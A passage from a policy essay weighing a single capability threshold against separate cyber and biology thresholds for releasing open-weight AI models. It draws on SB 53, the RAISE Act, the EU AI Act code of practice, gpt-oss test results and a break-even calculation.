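California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use one definition of catastrophe for both cyber and biological risks. They require companies to address the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a large cyberattack and a small biological one can both count. Neither figure limits how capable a model may be, and Anterola and colleagues note that California penalizes a developer only for breaking its own framework. A company whose framework has no cyber threshold therefore has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

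European rules are broader. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, and track and report serious incidents. Someone who substantially modifies a model can take on the developer's duties. In practice, this rule can reach a company that retrains GLM-5.3 for its customers, but it is unlikely to reach an anonymous person who posts a version with its refusals removed.

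In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose the results. Amodei's July post repeated the request for testing. Under this approach, one general measure would determine which models need testing, and separate tests would assess each danger. The approach would have closed the gap in the public record on GLM-5.3, but it would not by itself determine which results should stop a release.

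### The case for one threshold

A single threshold is easier to check. Anterola and colleagues complain that company thresholds are so hard to compare that a developer can claim commitments like its competitors' while doing much less. That would be much harder if every company had to meet the same number on the same test. But choosing the test is difficult. A general capability score is little help in judging a model trained specially for one domain, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and a cyber score is little help in judging a model's capabilities in biology.

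Supporters can reply that the skills are hard to separate. The gpt-oss tests offer some support for this, since the model failed at hacking mainly because it was a poor agent in general, and specialized training hardly helped. A better general model would probably have been better at hacking too. But in the same tests, the model came close to o3 in biology and could not get through a single simulated network. Skills that improve together over several years may still be far apart in the particular model being considered for release.

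With separate thresholds for biology and cyber, a developer can see what to fix, which a single combined score would conceal. This is useful even though all these skills come in one set of weights, so the developer has to stop at the lower threshold and may wonder why anyone should define the higher one. If a model fails only in biology, the company can filter the data for its next model and still release the coding skill. If it fails only in cyber, a delay while defenders patch may be enough.

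### The case for several

The argument for separate cyber and biology thresholds rests mostly on differences in repair time and in the size of the worst losses. Regulators can also change separate thresholds at different speeds. They could raise a cyber threshold after an uneventful year, but they should not do the same for biology.

One objection is that misuse will give some warning in both cyber and biology. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High level for cyber vague. But it considers misuse in either domain relatively low-stakes if the company can withdraw the model, because people would probably notice small misuse before large misuse. This reasoning fails for open weights, because nobody can withdraw the model after the warning. A warning is still more useful in cyber than in biology, because defenders can respond by patching.

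Separate thresholds can also encourage developers to examine one domain closely and another only lightly. Z.ai's public account of GLM-5.3 is an example, though the company may have done more in private. Requiring results for every domain would help, but biology's tests are weak enough that a developer could run them all and learn little. Cyber risks also vary by target, so a regulator who starts with two thresholds could end up with many, such as one for browsers and another for old industrial equipment. Meta already lists three catastrophic outcomes for cyber and three for chemical and biological weapons, but it applies the same decision rule to each.

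Finally, a model can pass separate tests for cyber and biology and still do more harm than good. In the earlier example, the break-even level was 1.14 for cyber with slow patching and 1.06 for biology with strong screening, so a model at 0.95 passes both tests. But each calculation set the harm in one domain against all the ordinary benefits of release, such as cheaper research, so together they count those benefits twice. Counting them once and adding the two harms gives 1 + 0.35c = 1.97c², which puts the break-even level at about 0.81. On these numbers, the model at 0.95 should not be released. A regulator with separate thresholds would therefore have to set each one lower than that domain alone would require, or add up the expected harm across domains before approving a release.
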